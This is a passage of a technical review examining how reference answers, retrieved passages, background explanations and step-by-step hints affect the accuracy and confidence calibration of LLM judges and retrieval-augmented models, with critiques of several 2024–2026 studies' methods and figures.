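Gemini gave the reference too much weight on the news summaries. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found the opposite problem on factual questions. When the experimenters replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, many judges relied on their own knowledge instead of the reference. Their grades became much less reliable, and common changes to the prompt didn't solve this.

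Prior knowledge probably explains the difference. A model's training may strongly favor one answer about the capital of a country but not about what a particular news article reported, so the model has little basis for rejecting a reference summary. A judge that rejects a false reference has the facts right but has not followed the grading procedure. Rejecting the reference causes errors when the reference is correct and the judge's knowledge is out of date.

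A judge may also use its own answer as a reference. On the HaluEval questions, Gemini wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw the answer alone and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question prompted the judge to recall its own answer and mark down anything different, although the two prompts also differed in wording. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer the question first and use their answer as a guide. They became better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but a judge that was confident in its own wrong answer penalised correct ones. High confidence and error then have the same cause, so the judge's confidence would be a poor guide to which verdicts a person should check.

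### Wrong documents, extra documents and short extracts

To test whether a source helps because of its content, Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini a document of similar length from another RAGTruth item as a placebo. They also hid the true source among irrelevant documents.

| Source shown to Gemini | Errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another item's source | 76% | 20.9 |
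| True source | 92% | 7.5 |
| True source among 2 irrelevant documents | 90% | – |
| True source among 10 irrelevant documents | 87% | – |

The judge raised more objections to everything when it had the wrong document, and some of the extra objections happened to match real errors. Counting only the errors found would have made the wrong document look like a 15-point improvement. The objections may have been reasonable, since a document about one subject doesn't support an answer about another. The judge erred by treating the document as the right one. In a working system, a faulty search could cause the same mistake, and the judge's verdict might not reveal it. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the right one did much less harm, with a loss of 5 points.

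Judges may not need the whole source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 answers by giving Gemini only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. Gemini found 90.8% of the errors with these sentences and 92.7% with the full source. False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer with the shorter text, so the result missed the threshold set in advance. The increase was about 12 complaints in total, since only 33 answers were error-free.

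The 98% figure is less impressive than it seems, because the judge still found 87% of the errors when those key sentences were removed from the source, or 94% of what it found with the full text. False complaints nearly tripled, so the key sentences mainly kept the judge from flagging correct claims. A judge tends to flag claims it can't find support for, so it catches most errors even without the relevant sentences.

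The form of the source also mattered. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 and recall dropped by only half a point. But when Gemini had to restate a long document before judging a summary of it, accuracy fell from 70% to 66.5%. Although the restatements were mostly faithful, they may have left out details Gemini needed.

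### Background information for safety judges

Some context helps a judge understand the item without changing the right verdict. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges whether users' requests were safe, with and without a short explanation of unfamiliar terms or events. For example, "learn Chinese" is sports slang implying that an underperforming player may end up playing in China. The judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models built for safety checks.

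The study measures a judge's sensitivity to context as the share of its verdicts that change:

sensitivity = (1 / N) × Σ 1[verdict on item i with context ≠ verdict on item i without context]

The bracketed term is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. Sensitivity counts changes in both directions, so it has to be read together with accuracy. If context corrects 15 out of 100 verdicts and makes 5 correct ones wrong, sensitivity is 20% and accuracy rises by 10 points. If it corrects 10 and makes 10 wrong, sensitivity is still 20% but accuracy stays the same. For safe-or-unsafe verdicts, accuracy can't change by more than the sensitivity. A judge's confidence can change by more than that, since it may go from 60% to 95% sure that a request is safe without changing its verdict.

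On 194 English requests that used slang or events from after July 2024, the explanations raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average, with effects ranging from a gain of 0.09 for a GPT-OSS model to a slight loss for Qwen3. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the explanations gave no consistent benefit, and judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of the items. Alloula and colleagues attribute this to the judges' prior knowledge, because judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words. This would be correct updating, since explaining a term the judge already understands should change little. Some of the changes may also be noise, since the judges' outputs varied a little even when the input was identical. Comparing two runs without context would show how many changes to expect from noise alone.

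Explanations taken from other requests hardly affected the judges' average performance, unlike the wrong source documents that Gemini received. A judge can easily ignore an explanation of a term that doesn't appear in the request, but a wrong source is harder to ignore because the judge's task is to check every claim against it.

The judges adapted much less to changes in the safety policy itself, which is part of the instruction and not context in the sense used here, but is a useful comparison. One altered policy made every mention of sexual content unsafe and every mention of self-harm safe, and another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when more than 15% should have changed. When the researchers called the two labels "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges made more than twice as many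 changes. They could evidently apply the new rules but kept using the idea of safety they had learned in training. The study doesn't report the judges' confidence, so we can't tell whether it was lower when they departed from the policy.

### Choosing between answers based on a document

A judge given the right source may still not use it well. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 response pairs, each with its source document. Judges had to pick the better response using four criteria in order of priority: whether a refusal to answer was justified, faithfulness to the document, completeness, and conciseness. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

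| Better response | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | SFRJudge-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer, not a refusal | 96% | 95% | 92% | 88% |
| A refusal, not an answer | 48% | 34% | 52% | 32% |
| The more faithful answer | 84% | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| The more faithful summary | 59% | 58% | 50% | 55% |
| The more concise answer | 15% | 21% | 20% | 45% |
| Average of all eight parts | 55% | 53% | 52% | 51% |

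None of the other 16 judges tested had a higher average than these four, though a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 tied with SFRJudge-70B. All of them date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores may not reflect how a current judge would do. Accuracy also varied widely with the type of error. The judges nearly always rejected an unnecessary refusal, which was the error in the house-extension example, but often preferred an invented answer to a justified refusal. A judge that simply favored substantive answers would produce this pattern without reading the document closely. On conciseness, three of the four did worse than guessing, probably because they preferred longer responses.

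A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges. Accuracy was about 20 points lower when they counted a verdict as correct only if the judge had used the correct criterion. Taking the majority of ten runs rarely helped, and neither did using a panel of three judges, whose verdicts agreed little more often than chance. Agreement between such judges would therefore be a weak basis for confidence. The benchmark always supplies the document and doesn't record the judges' confidence, so it can't show how much the document helps or whether it widens the gap between confidence and accuracy.

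Accuracy was lower with longer documents mainly when the responses were also long. For responses of more than 256 tokens, the average accuracy of six strong judges was 58% with the shortest documents and 21% with the longest. For the shortest responses, it was 57% with the shortest documents and 64% with the longest. The mix of tasks may explain part of the drop, because the question-answering pairs that tested conciseness had longer responses and documents than those that tested faithfulness, and the judges did badly on conciseness anyway.

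## Language models given retrieved passages

Source documents helped judges partly because an experimenter had chosen the right ones. In practice, a search system often chooses them, and it makes mistakes. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever searches a large collection of texts for the few passages that best match a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then answers with no guarantee that the passages are true or contain the answer.

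Fact-checking judges also often get their evidence by searching for a claim and reading the top results. A judge can determine whether a summary is faithful by comparing it with its source, but a retrieved passage is only evidence and may be wrong. The experiments below tested models that answered questions and rated their own answers, so they apply to judges only by analogy. Models tend to be more confident in their own answers than in others', so judges' confidence levels may differ from those in the experiments even if retrieved passages shift them in the same direction.

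### Calibration with a real search system

NOVA (Liu et al., January 2026) tested four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, and versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. Each model read three Wikipedia passages per question, then gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. Averaged over four question sets, expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the retriever. ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, and from 0.57 to 0.76 on Bamboogle, a set of 150 multi-step questions.

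These figures show that the models were badly calibrated with retrieved passages, but not that the passages were to blame. That requires the same models' results without passages, which are in the paper's appendix:

| Model | ECE, no passages | ECE, keyword search | ECE, neural search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
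| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Real retrieval improved the average calibration of all four models. StrategyQA was the exception, with slightly higher ECE for three of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that retrieved passages help a model recall relevant knowledge and detect gaps in it. A simpler explanation is that the passages made more answers correct. The comparison includes ECE and AUROC but not accuracy or mean confidence, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

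### Unhelpful passages beside a supporting one

A second experiment isolates the effect of bad passages. Liu and colleagues gave each model one passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two others that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. The added passages were of three kinds:

- Irrelevant passages were about another subject.
- Related passages mentioned the right people, the right kind of relationship or the right theme, but didn't contain the answer.
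- Contradictory passages supported a specific wrong answer.

Because the question and the supporting passage stayed the same, any change must come from the added text. The figures below are averages over the four question sets and three positions of the supporting passage.

| Passages shown | ECE, Llama 3.1 | AUROC, Llama 3.1 | ECE, R1 Llama | AUROC, R1 Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting only | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
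| Supporting + 2 irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Supporting + 2 related | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Supporting + 2 contradictory | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Mean confidence rose with both irrelevant and related passages on the two sets for which the paper charts it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of more text makes models falsely certain. The irrelevant passages are a fair control because they add text without useful information, so this is some of the most direct evidence for that idea, but the effect on calibration was modest. For R1 Llama, the rise in ECE stayed within the paper's margin of error on every set (3.5 points, or 8 for the smaller Bamboogle). Llama 3.1 was affected more, and its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones fell most of the way to chance. Even so, its ECE of 0.16 was far below the 0.54 it had without any passages.

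Contradictory passages harmed calibration much more. ECE rose by 31.6 and 35.1 percentage points on the two charted sets (the paper writes these increases with percent signs). Over all four sets, ECE was more than four times as high as with the supporting passage alone. Mean confidence stayed about level, so the models must have become much less accurate. If they were overconfident at nearly every confidence level, accuracy on those two sets fell by at least 30 points.

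Some of that fall may be reasonable. On a yes-or-no question, two contradictory passages must support the same wrong answer, while only one passage supports the right answer. A reader with no other knowledge would side with the majority and be wrong. Llama 3.1 had an AUROC between 0.29 and 0.40 on StrategyQA in this condition, so it was usually more confident when wrong than when right. On open questions, the two contradictory passages could support different wrong answers, and a careful reader would then notice that all three passages disagreed and be less confident.

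Passage order also affected calibration. With contradictory passages, Llama 3.1's average ECE was 0.53 when the supporting passage came first and 0.45 when it came last. An experiment that always puts the supporting passage in the same place therefore measures the effect of position along with that of the passages.

### Medical questions with and without a supporting document

In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) varied the documents in a similar way, but also included a condition with only irrelevant ones. Nine models answered 2,206 four-option medical exam questions from MedMCQA. The supporting document was an explanation of the right answer, and the irrelevant ones came from other questions. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to its top option, after the probabilities of the four options were scaled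 to add up to 100%.

The paper gives average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting these averages by accuracy gives the mean confidence, shown here beside accuracy for three models with the documents placed before the question:

| Documents shown | Phi-3.5: confidence / accuracy | Qwen2.5 72B: confidence / accuracy | Llama 2 70B: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% / 52% | 63% / 60% | 40% / 38% |
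| 3 irrelevant | 85% / 52% | 66% / 46% | 39% / 32% |
| Supporting only | 96% / 86% | 81% / 90% | 50% / 73% |
| Supporting + 2 irrelevant | 96% / 85% | 78% / 86% | 51% / 75% |

Three irrelevant documents raised the confidence of Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, by about 28 points while its accuracy stayed the same. Oskamp found the same pattern in psychologists, but the added context widened the gap between confidence and accuracy less than it did for Phi-3.5. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that irrelevant documents rarely increase confidence, and they name Phi-3.5 among the models that handled documents well, but their own figures for Phi-3.5 contradict this.

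For Qwen2.5 72B, the gap widened mainly because accuracy fell by about 15 points, while confidence rose only slightly. For Qwen2.5 14B, the gap was about 12 points in both conditions. On a second set, PubMedQA, irrelevant documents lowered Phi-3.5's accuracy from 33% to 22%, while its confidence stayed around 80%. The same kind of context can therefore widen the same model's gap by raising confidence on one set of questions and by lowering accuracy on another.

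The supporting document made two of the three models underconfident. Llama 2's accuracy rose by 34 points and its confidence by about 11, which left it underconfident by 22 points. Qwen2.5 72B went from slightly overconfident without documents to 9 points underconfident with the supporting one. This partly fits the pattern that Augenblick and colleagues found in people, who infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. However, Phi-3.5 remained overconfident with the supporting document, and Llama 2 hardly reacted to the irrelevant ones.

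Adding two irrelevant documents to the supporting one changed very little for these three models. It affected Meditron, a 70-billion-parameter medical model, more: accuracy fell from 68% to 54% while confidence rose from about 50% to 52%. Meditron had been underconfident, so the drop brought its accuracy closer to its confidence. Its calibration error therefore fell from 18 points to 8, which a researcher looking only at that measure would have counted as a benefit.

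Llama 3.1 70B was right 59% of the time without documents. Whichever documents it was given, including the one that explained the right answer, it was right 21% of the time, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. A fault in the prompt or the scoring is more likely than a real effect of context, so this model's results are weak evidence about calibration.

### Refusals and stated confidence

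Models can also decline to answer, which complicates the comparison. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama model on English questions and a Qwen model on Chinese ones, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* They varied the number of supporting and unhelpful documents and measured confidence in nine ways. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for two of these measures, the confidence the model states when simply asked and the agreement among 16 runs.

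| Documents shown | Stated, English | Sampling, English | Stated, Chinese | Sampling, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 1 supporting, 9 unhelpful | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 1 supporting, 19 unhelpful | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 5 supporting, 5 unhelpful | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are very well calibrated when one document supports the answer, and worse when none does. The good result with a supporting document may partly reflect higher accuracy, because the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right. In a related test, Qwen's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 41% without documents to 86% with one supporting document among nine unhelpful ones, and its Brier score fell from 0.245 to 0.079. If a model always reported its average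 accuracy as its confidence, the same rise in accuracy would have lowered its score from 0.24 to 0.12. Accuracy alone could therefore explain most of the improvement, although Qwen's score fell by more than this.

When a supporting document was present, increasing the number of unhelpful documents from 9 to 19 barely changed sampling confidence. This suggests that adding text does not by itself raise confidence and worsen calibration. The first few extra passages may cause all the harm, since NOVA compared none with two, but neither study tested the range in between.

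The second half of the conclusion depends on how confidence is measured. With only unhelpful documents, the calibration of sampling confidence worsened in English and hardly changed in Chinese, while that of stated confidence improved in both languages, and greatly in English. Similarly, in NOVA, Llama 3.1 had an average ECE of 0.27 with only irrelevant passages, about half of its 0.54 with no passages, though the prompts may have differed. Adding an irrelevant passage to a supporting one raised its ECE. A model may respond to unhelpful passages by stating lower confidence, which improves calibration if it was badly overconfident without them.

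Refusals could produce the same improvement even if the model were no better at judging its confidence. Zhou and colleagues left refusals out of the scores in the table. In their related test, ten unhelpful documents raised Qwen's refusal rate from 3% to 36%, and it refused 36% of the questions it should have been able to answer. The Brier scores with and without documents therefore cover different questions, and a model that refuses when it is least sure will look better on those that remain. NOVA instead counts an answer as wrong unless it contains the right one, so a reply of "unknown" with 0% confidence is scored as wrong but perfectly calibrated.

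*Sufficient Context* (2024) classifies documents by whether they are sufficient to infer the answer, a stricter test than whether they are on topic, and uses a language model to grade each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination. Reporting the share of each grade separately for sufficient and insufficient documents would show whether insufficient context led a model to answer wrongly or to abstain. One printed version of the prompts swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", so anyone who reuses the prompts should check them first.

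### Why the studies seem to disagree

The conclusions differ partly because the studies start from different baselines. NOVA's controlled experiment starts with a supporting passage alone and finds that adding unhelpful passages does harm. Zhou and colleagues start with no documents and find a large benefit from adding a supporting document along with unhelpful ones. Both findings can be true, and NOVA's own figures show both. Designers need Zhou and colleagues' comparison to decide whether to add a search system, and NOVA's to decide how many passages to include or how strictly to filter them.

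"Irrelevant" also has different meanings in these studies. Ozaki's irrelevant documents came from unrelated medical questions, and NOVA's were about another subject. Zhou's team chose unhelpful documents that resembled the question in wording and meaning, so those documents are more like NOVA's related passages. They should be harder to ignore, which may be why they lowered Qwen's accuracy from 41% to 17%.

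The studies also measured confidence differently. NOVA asked models to state a number, Ozaki's team used the probability of a forced choice, and Zhou's team compared several methods, which sometimes moved in opposite directions on the same questions. A model can express doubt in its answer through a stated number, but it can't refuse to answer when the choice is forced. No study used every measure with every combination of passages on the same models, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement each difference explains.

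All the models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no proprietary models and none above 8 billion parameters. Larger size did not protect Ozaki's models, as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost more accuracy to irrelevant documents than the 14-billion-parameter version. Current frontier models would need to be tested separately to see whether they resist irrelevant documents better.

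### Training models to handle bad passages

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model's answer and confidence should respond to retrieved passages:

1. If passages contradict one another, the model should ignore them and answer from its own knowledge, with the confidence it would have had without them.
2. If some passages are irrelevant, the answer and confidence should be the same as if those passages were absent.
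3. If no passage helps, the model should again answer from its own knowledge.

To teach these rules, they collected 16 responses from each model to each of about 6,000 training questions. The model had to classify every passage, apply the rules, give an answer, and state its confidence. A program discarded responses that misclassified a passage or skipped the rules, then kept the remaining response with the lowest Brier score for each question. Balancing the types of passages left 1,945 examples for fine-tuning each model.

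Average ECE over the four models fell from 0.41 to 0.30, and AUROC rose for all of them. With real search results, which the models had not seen in training, ECE fell by 15 points with keyword search and 19 with neural search. Simply putting the rules in the prompt achieved about half of the 11-point reduction in ECE on the main test, but lowered AUROC for three of the four models. Even after training, all four models had an ECE above 0.25 on the main test, the level above which the paper cites ECE as unsatisfactory.

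The second rule is hard to dispute, since evidence that carries no information should not change a probability estimate. The third is nearly as hard to dispute, although a failed search can be informative. If a thorough search finds no trace of an alleged event, the event is less likely to have happened.

### Should a model ignore conflicting evidence?

The first rule is right only in special cases. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model is 60% confident in A from its own knowledge. If two independent and equally reliable passages disagree, they cancel out, and the model should stay at 60%, as the rule requires. But suppose the source of the passage for B is right 90% of the time and the source of the passage for A only 60%. The odds in favour of A are then 1.5 × (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 0.25, so the model should switch to B with 80% confidence. If it followed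 the rule, it would stay with A and be wrong 80% of the time.

The rule can make the model discard a correct answer. In one example from the paper, the question was which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from. One passage gave the right answer, Rigel VII, and two others gave different wrong ones. Before training, Llama 3.1 chose one of the wrong planets with 80% confidence. After training, it detected the conflict, disregarded the passages and answered "Xenon Prime", which was in none of them, with 10% confidence.

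The second response is much better calibrated, but it is no more accurate and arguably less useful. A model that picked one of the three planets at random and reported 33% confidence would also be calibrated, and it would be right a third of the time. Yet its expected Brier score would be 0.22, which is worse than the 0.01 for a wrong answer given with very low confidence. The training procedure chose examples by this score, so a wrong answer with 0% confidence ranked equally with a right answer with 100%. This may have trained models to give up when they could have made a reasonable guess.

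Liu and colleagues defend the rule as a cautious fallback for calibration, not a way to find the truth. They accept that a contradictory passage may be right and the model's knowledge out of date, but argue that the model often can't tell which source to believe. They also report that the rule doesn't reduce accuracy, but accuracy fell by about 5 points for Llama 3.1, the model whose ECE improved most. It rose by 1 to 2 points for three other models. These figures are averages over all types of passages, so gains on other questions could hide a larger loss on questions with conflicting passages.

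The calibration benefit seems real. ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.37 to 0.33 for Qwen2.5 when the researchers used the trained model's responses only for questions with at least two passages that each pointed to an answer, and kept the original responses for the rest. But lower confidence alone could have produced much of this drop, without the instruction to disregard the passages.

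A less drastic method is to measure how much the passages change the model's uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues ran the model with and without documents and used the difference to decide whether it should answer from its own knowledge, use the documents or decline to answer. With ten unhelpful documents, 52% of outcomes were right answers or justified refusals, compared with 44% for a simple confidence threshold. The method also reduced unjustified refusals from 77% to 28%. It needs labelled examples to set its thresholds, and the test didn't include contradictory documents.

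The first rule would be especially risky for a fact-checking judge. People add retrieval to a judge largely because its knowledge is incomplete or out of date, and sources are most likely to conflict about recent or disputed events, where that knowledge is weakest. A judge could instead compare the sources' dates and reliability, give the best-supported verdict with suitably low confidence, and send the item to a person if the conflict remains.

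## Language models given information step by step

In the retrieval experiments, the model received all its passages at once. In a conversation, information arrives a piece at a time, as it did for Oskamp's judges, so researchers can measure the model's confidence after each piece and check whether it changes with the evidence or just grows with the amount of text.

### One hint at a time

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B) by giving each model a series of hints about an unknown answer. After each hint the model guessed, and the researchers measured its confidence in that guess. In one game the answer was a city, and the hints might reveal that it was in Asia, then that it was inland, then that its climate was tropical. A second game was a version of Twenty Questions, and two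 further sets used quiz questions whose clues become easier. The hints were written in advance, so a model's skill at asking questions did not affect the results.

The researchers measured stated confidence, with and without reasoning first, and sampling confidence. They also used two probes based on token probability:

- The "true" probe shows the model its answer and asks whether it is true or false.
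- The "sufficient" probe asks whether the hints alone are enough to conclude that this answer is the only correct one.

Suppose the hints fit two cities equally well and the model names one of them. It should be 50% confident that its answer is true but certain that the hints are not sufficient to identify the city. The sufficient probe therefore doesn't measure the chance of being right, and a model that answered it perfectly would look underconfident whenever a few candidates remained.

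To measure calibration, Zhang and colleagues sorted the guesses by how far through the game they came, so that the third of six hints counts as halfway. They then compared mean confidence with accuracy at each level:

InfoECE = (1 / B) × Σ |acc_b − conf_b|

where B is the number of levels. If mean confidence is 60%, 70% and 80% at three levels and accuracy is 10%, 40% and 90%, the gaps are 50, 30 and −10 points and InfoECE is 30. Overconfidence at one level can't cancel underconfidence at another, but errors on different questions at the same level still cancel.

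These are the InfoECE values for the city game, in percentage points, with accuracy averaged over all the hints:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated | Sampling | "True" probe | "Sufficient" probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 75 | 38 | 67 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19% | 66 | 57 | 80 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 49 | 51 | 38 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 16% | 67 | 69 | 58 | 28 |

The sufficient probe did best for every model, but the game's design favoured it. Guesses were usually wrong, so any measure that stayed low would score well. Each game also ended only when a language model had found the answer and decided that no other city fitted, which is nearly the same test as the probe's. In Twenty Questions, the sufficient probe was no better than the "true" probe for Qwen2.5 72B (46 against 42). On the quiz sets, where even the first clue in principle identifies one answer, sampling confidence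 beat the sufficient probe in five of eight comparisons.

The published InfoECE of 96 for Llama 3.1 70B on a quiz set, where the model stated its confidence after reasoning, is almost certainly a mistake. The model was right 48% of the time on that set, so it could have been at most about 52 points overconfident.

### Does confidence rise with each hint?

Kendall's tau measures how steadily confidence rises. It compares every pair of turns in a game:

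tau = (pairs in which the later confidence is higher − pairs in which it is lower) / all pairs

If confidence goes from 40% to 60%, 50% and then 80%, the later value is higher in five of the six pairs and lower in one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Zhang and colleagues treat a steady rise as the ideal, but a good reasoner's confidence should rise on average, not at every step. If a hint rules out the city it thought most likely, its next-best guess may deserve less confidence than the first one did.

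In the city game, tau for the sufficient probe was between 0.51 and 0.84. Sampling confidence showed almost no trend for Llama 3.1 70B, with a tau of 0.03. When the researchers measured the same model's confidence in the correct city at every turn, instead of in its current guess, tau for sampling rose to 0.63. Much of the unsteadiness therefore came from the model changing its guess.

Confidence in a fixed answer is closer to what a judge reports, since the answer a judge assesses doesn't change as it reads more. However, the fixed answers in this experiment were all correct, so it didn't test whether a model becomes less confident in a wrong answer as evidence against it arrives, which a judge also has to do.

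### Hints with no information

Tau doesn't show whether confidence rises because of the hints or because the conversation is getting longer. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues replaced the latest hint with a placebo, such as a question about whether the city has people living in it, answered "yes". The table shows the average change in confidence from the previous turn, in percentage points, across the four models.

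| Confidence measure | Cities, empty hint | Cities, real hint | Twenty Questions, empty hint | Twenty Questions, real hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | −0.1 | +2.4 | −1.9 | +2.6 |
| Stated after reasoning | −0.2 | +5.7 | −0.7 | +3.4 |
| Sampling | −1.8 | +9.8 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| "True" probe | +5.6 | +14.1 | −3.9 | +0.5 |
| "Sufficient" probe | −10.7 | +3.6 | −3.9 | +12.5 |

The "true" probe gives the clearest sign of confidence growing with length. In the city game, confidence on this probe rose by an average of 5.64 points after an empty hint and 14.07 after a real one. The rise after empty hints was significant for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B (11.75 points) and Qwen2.5 72B (14.61). For Llama 3.1 8B, the empty hint raised confidence more than the real one did. In Twenty Questions, however, confidence on the probe fell after empty hints, so length doesn't raise it in general.

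Sampling confidence tracked the information well in the city game but differed little between the two kinds of hint in Twenty Questions, where empty hints raised it by about 5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 6 for Qwen2.5 7B. Stated confidence barely changed on average after either kind of hint, but it changed a lot in some individual models. For example, a real hint in the city game lowered it by 9 points for Qwen2.5 7B.

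The sufficient probe separated real hints from empty ones best, by about 14 points in one game and 16 in the other. Its score falls after an empty hint, which Zhang and colleagues consider a strength. The fall does guard against overconfidence, but an evaluator that updates correctly would not change its score after an empty hint, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 41% to 20%. Perhaps a model that has just read an empty hint answers partly about that hint instead of all the hints together. The probe also failed to separate the two kinds of hint for Qwen2.5 72B in the city game, where the score fell by 13 points after real hints and 12 after empty ones.

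The placebo results include confidence but not accuracy, so they can't show how real hints changed the gap between the two. Empty hints should leave accuracy roughly unchanged, so almost all of the rise in the "true" probe would widen the gap.

The form of the hints mattered as well as their content. When the models read a short summary of the hints instead of the conversation, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average. But the sufficient probe fell from 63% to 13% for Qwen2.5 7B in Twenty Questions, and Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence in the city game rose from 81% to 88%.

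The results above come from conversations in which the new information was either helpful or empty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied misleading messages in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*. Llama 3.1 8B answered factual questions and then received a message urging it to change its answer. When confidence was measured by the likelihood of the answer's tokens, ECE rose by 20, 14 and 10 points on three question sets. The model also changed many correct answers to wrong ones. When confidence was measured by sampling, ECE rose by 8 points on one set and hardly changed or fell slightly on the other two. The choice of confidence measure can therefore change the conclusion about how much harm the messages did.

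### Taking parts of a passage away

Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, varied how much information GPT-4o mini received by removing text. He asked it 400 questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a phrase in an accompanying paragraph. The model answered each question ten times in each of five conditions: with the whole paragraph, with the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, and with none of it. He measured sampling confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and accuracy as the share that gave the correct answer.

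Accuracy and confidence both fell as the paragraph shrank, but accuracy fell faster, so the model became more overconfident. The gap was largest in a context-sensitive subset of 148 questions, where accuracy fell to 5% while confidence was still 52%. In other words, giving the model more of the paragraph raised its accuracy much more than its confidence and narrowed the gap, which is the opposite of what happened with Oskamp's judges.

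Van Buuren chose the questions in this subset by their results, which makes the contrast larger. A question qualified only if the paragraph raised accuracy by at least 60 points, so accuracy without the paragraph could not exceed 40%. The model's answers also had to vary between runs without the paragraph and agree when it was given, which with ten runs meant all ten had to match. Confidence with the full paragraph therefore had to be 100%, and accuracy almost had to be 100% too. The full sample, which had no such conditions, showed the same pattern less strongly.

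His way of measuring accuracy also exaggerates overconfidence. The right answer can't appear in more runs than the most common answer does, apart from small differences in wording, so the measured gap between confidence and accuracy can almost never be negative. Suppose a model gives answer A in 60% of runs and B in 40%, and over many such questions the more common answer is right 60% of the time and the other is right 40% of the time. This model is calibrated, but only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of its runs are right, so it looks overconfident by 8 points. This effect can't explain the whole gap in the subset, because a calibrated model with 52% confidence would be right in at least 0.52 × 0.52 = 27% of runs, not 5%. But the selection of questions also lowered accuracy, so it's hard to tell how much overconfidence remains.

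### Entropy as an alternative

Van Buuren recommends measuring the spread of the answers with entropy:

H = −Σ p_k × log(p_k)

where p_k is the share of runs that gave answer k. Entropy is 0 when all runs agree and grows as the answers scatter. If ten runs split five and five between two answers, confidence is 50% and entropy is 0.69. If five runs agree and the other five each give a different answer, confidence is still 50% but entropy is 1.50. The second pattern suggests a model that is guessing, and sampling confidence can't distinguish it from the first.

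Entropy predicted accuracy slightly better than confidence did. With half the paragraph, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy across the full sample, while confidence explained 19%. Entropy was also 81% lower on average with the full paragraph than with none, so it responded strongly to information.

Entropy is not a probability, however, so researchers can't subtract accuracy from it to get a calibration gap. It also fails to detect mistakes that the model makes every time. Without the paragraph, GPT-4o mini consistently said that AFC stood for "Asian Football Confederation" or something close to it, but the paragraph was about the American Football Conference. About 10% of the questions followed this pattern, with entropy close to zero and a wrong answer.

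Entropy adds nothing to sampling confidence for the many judges that choose between only two verdicts. The share of runs that give one verdict determines the share that give the other, so the two measures always rank items identically. Entropy could still help with graders that choose from a scale of marks, but that would need a separate test, because van Buuren used one small model from 2024 and short factual answers.

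### The same reasoning in different surroundings

Added context can change both a model's reasoning and its confidence in that reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) isolated the effect on confidence by holding the reasoning fixed. Qwen3 32B solved mathematics problems from MATH-500. The researchers cut off the last 64 tokens of its reasoning and had the model rate its confidence in the partial solution. They then had it rate the same partial solution with unrelated text before the problem, either passages from Shakespeare or an earlier exchange about a different problem.

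For reasoning that the model had originally produced without extra text, this is how often it chose the highest of ten confidence categories:

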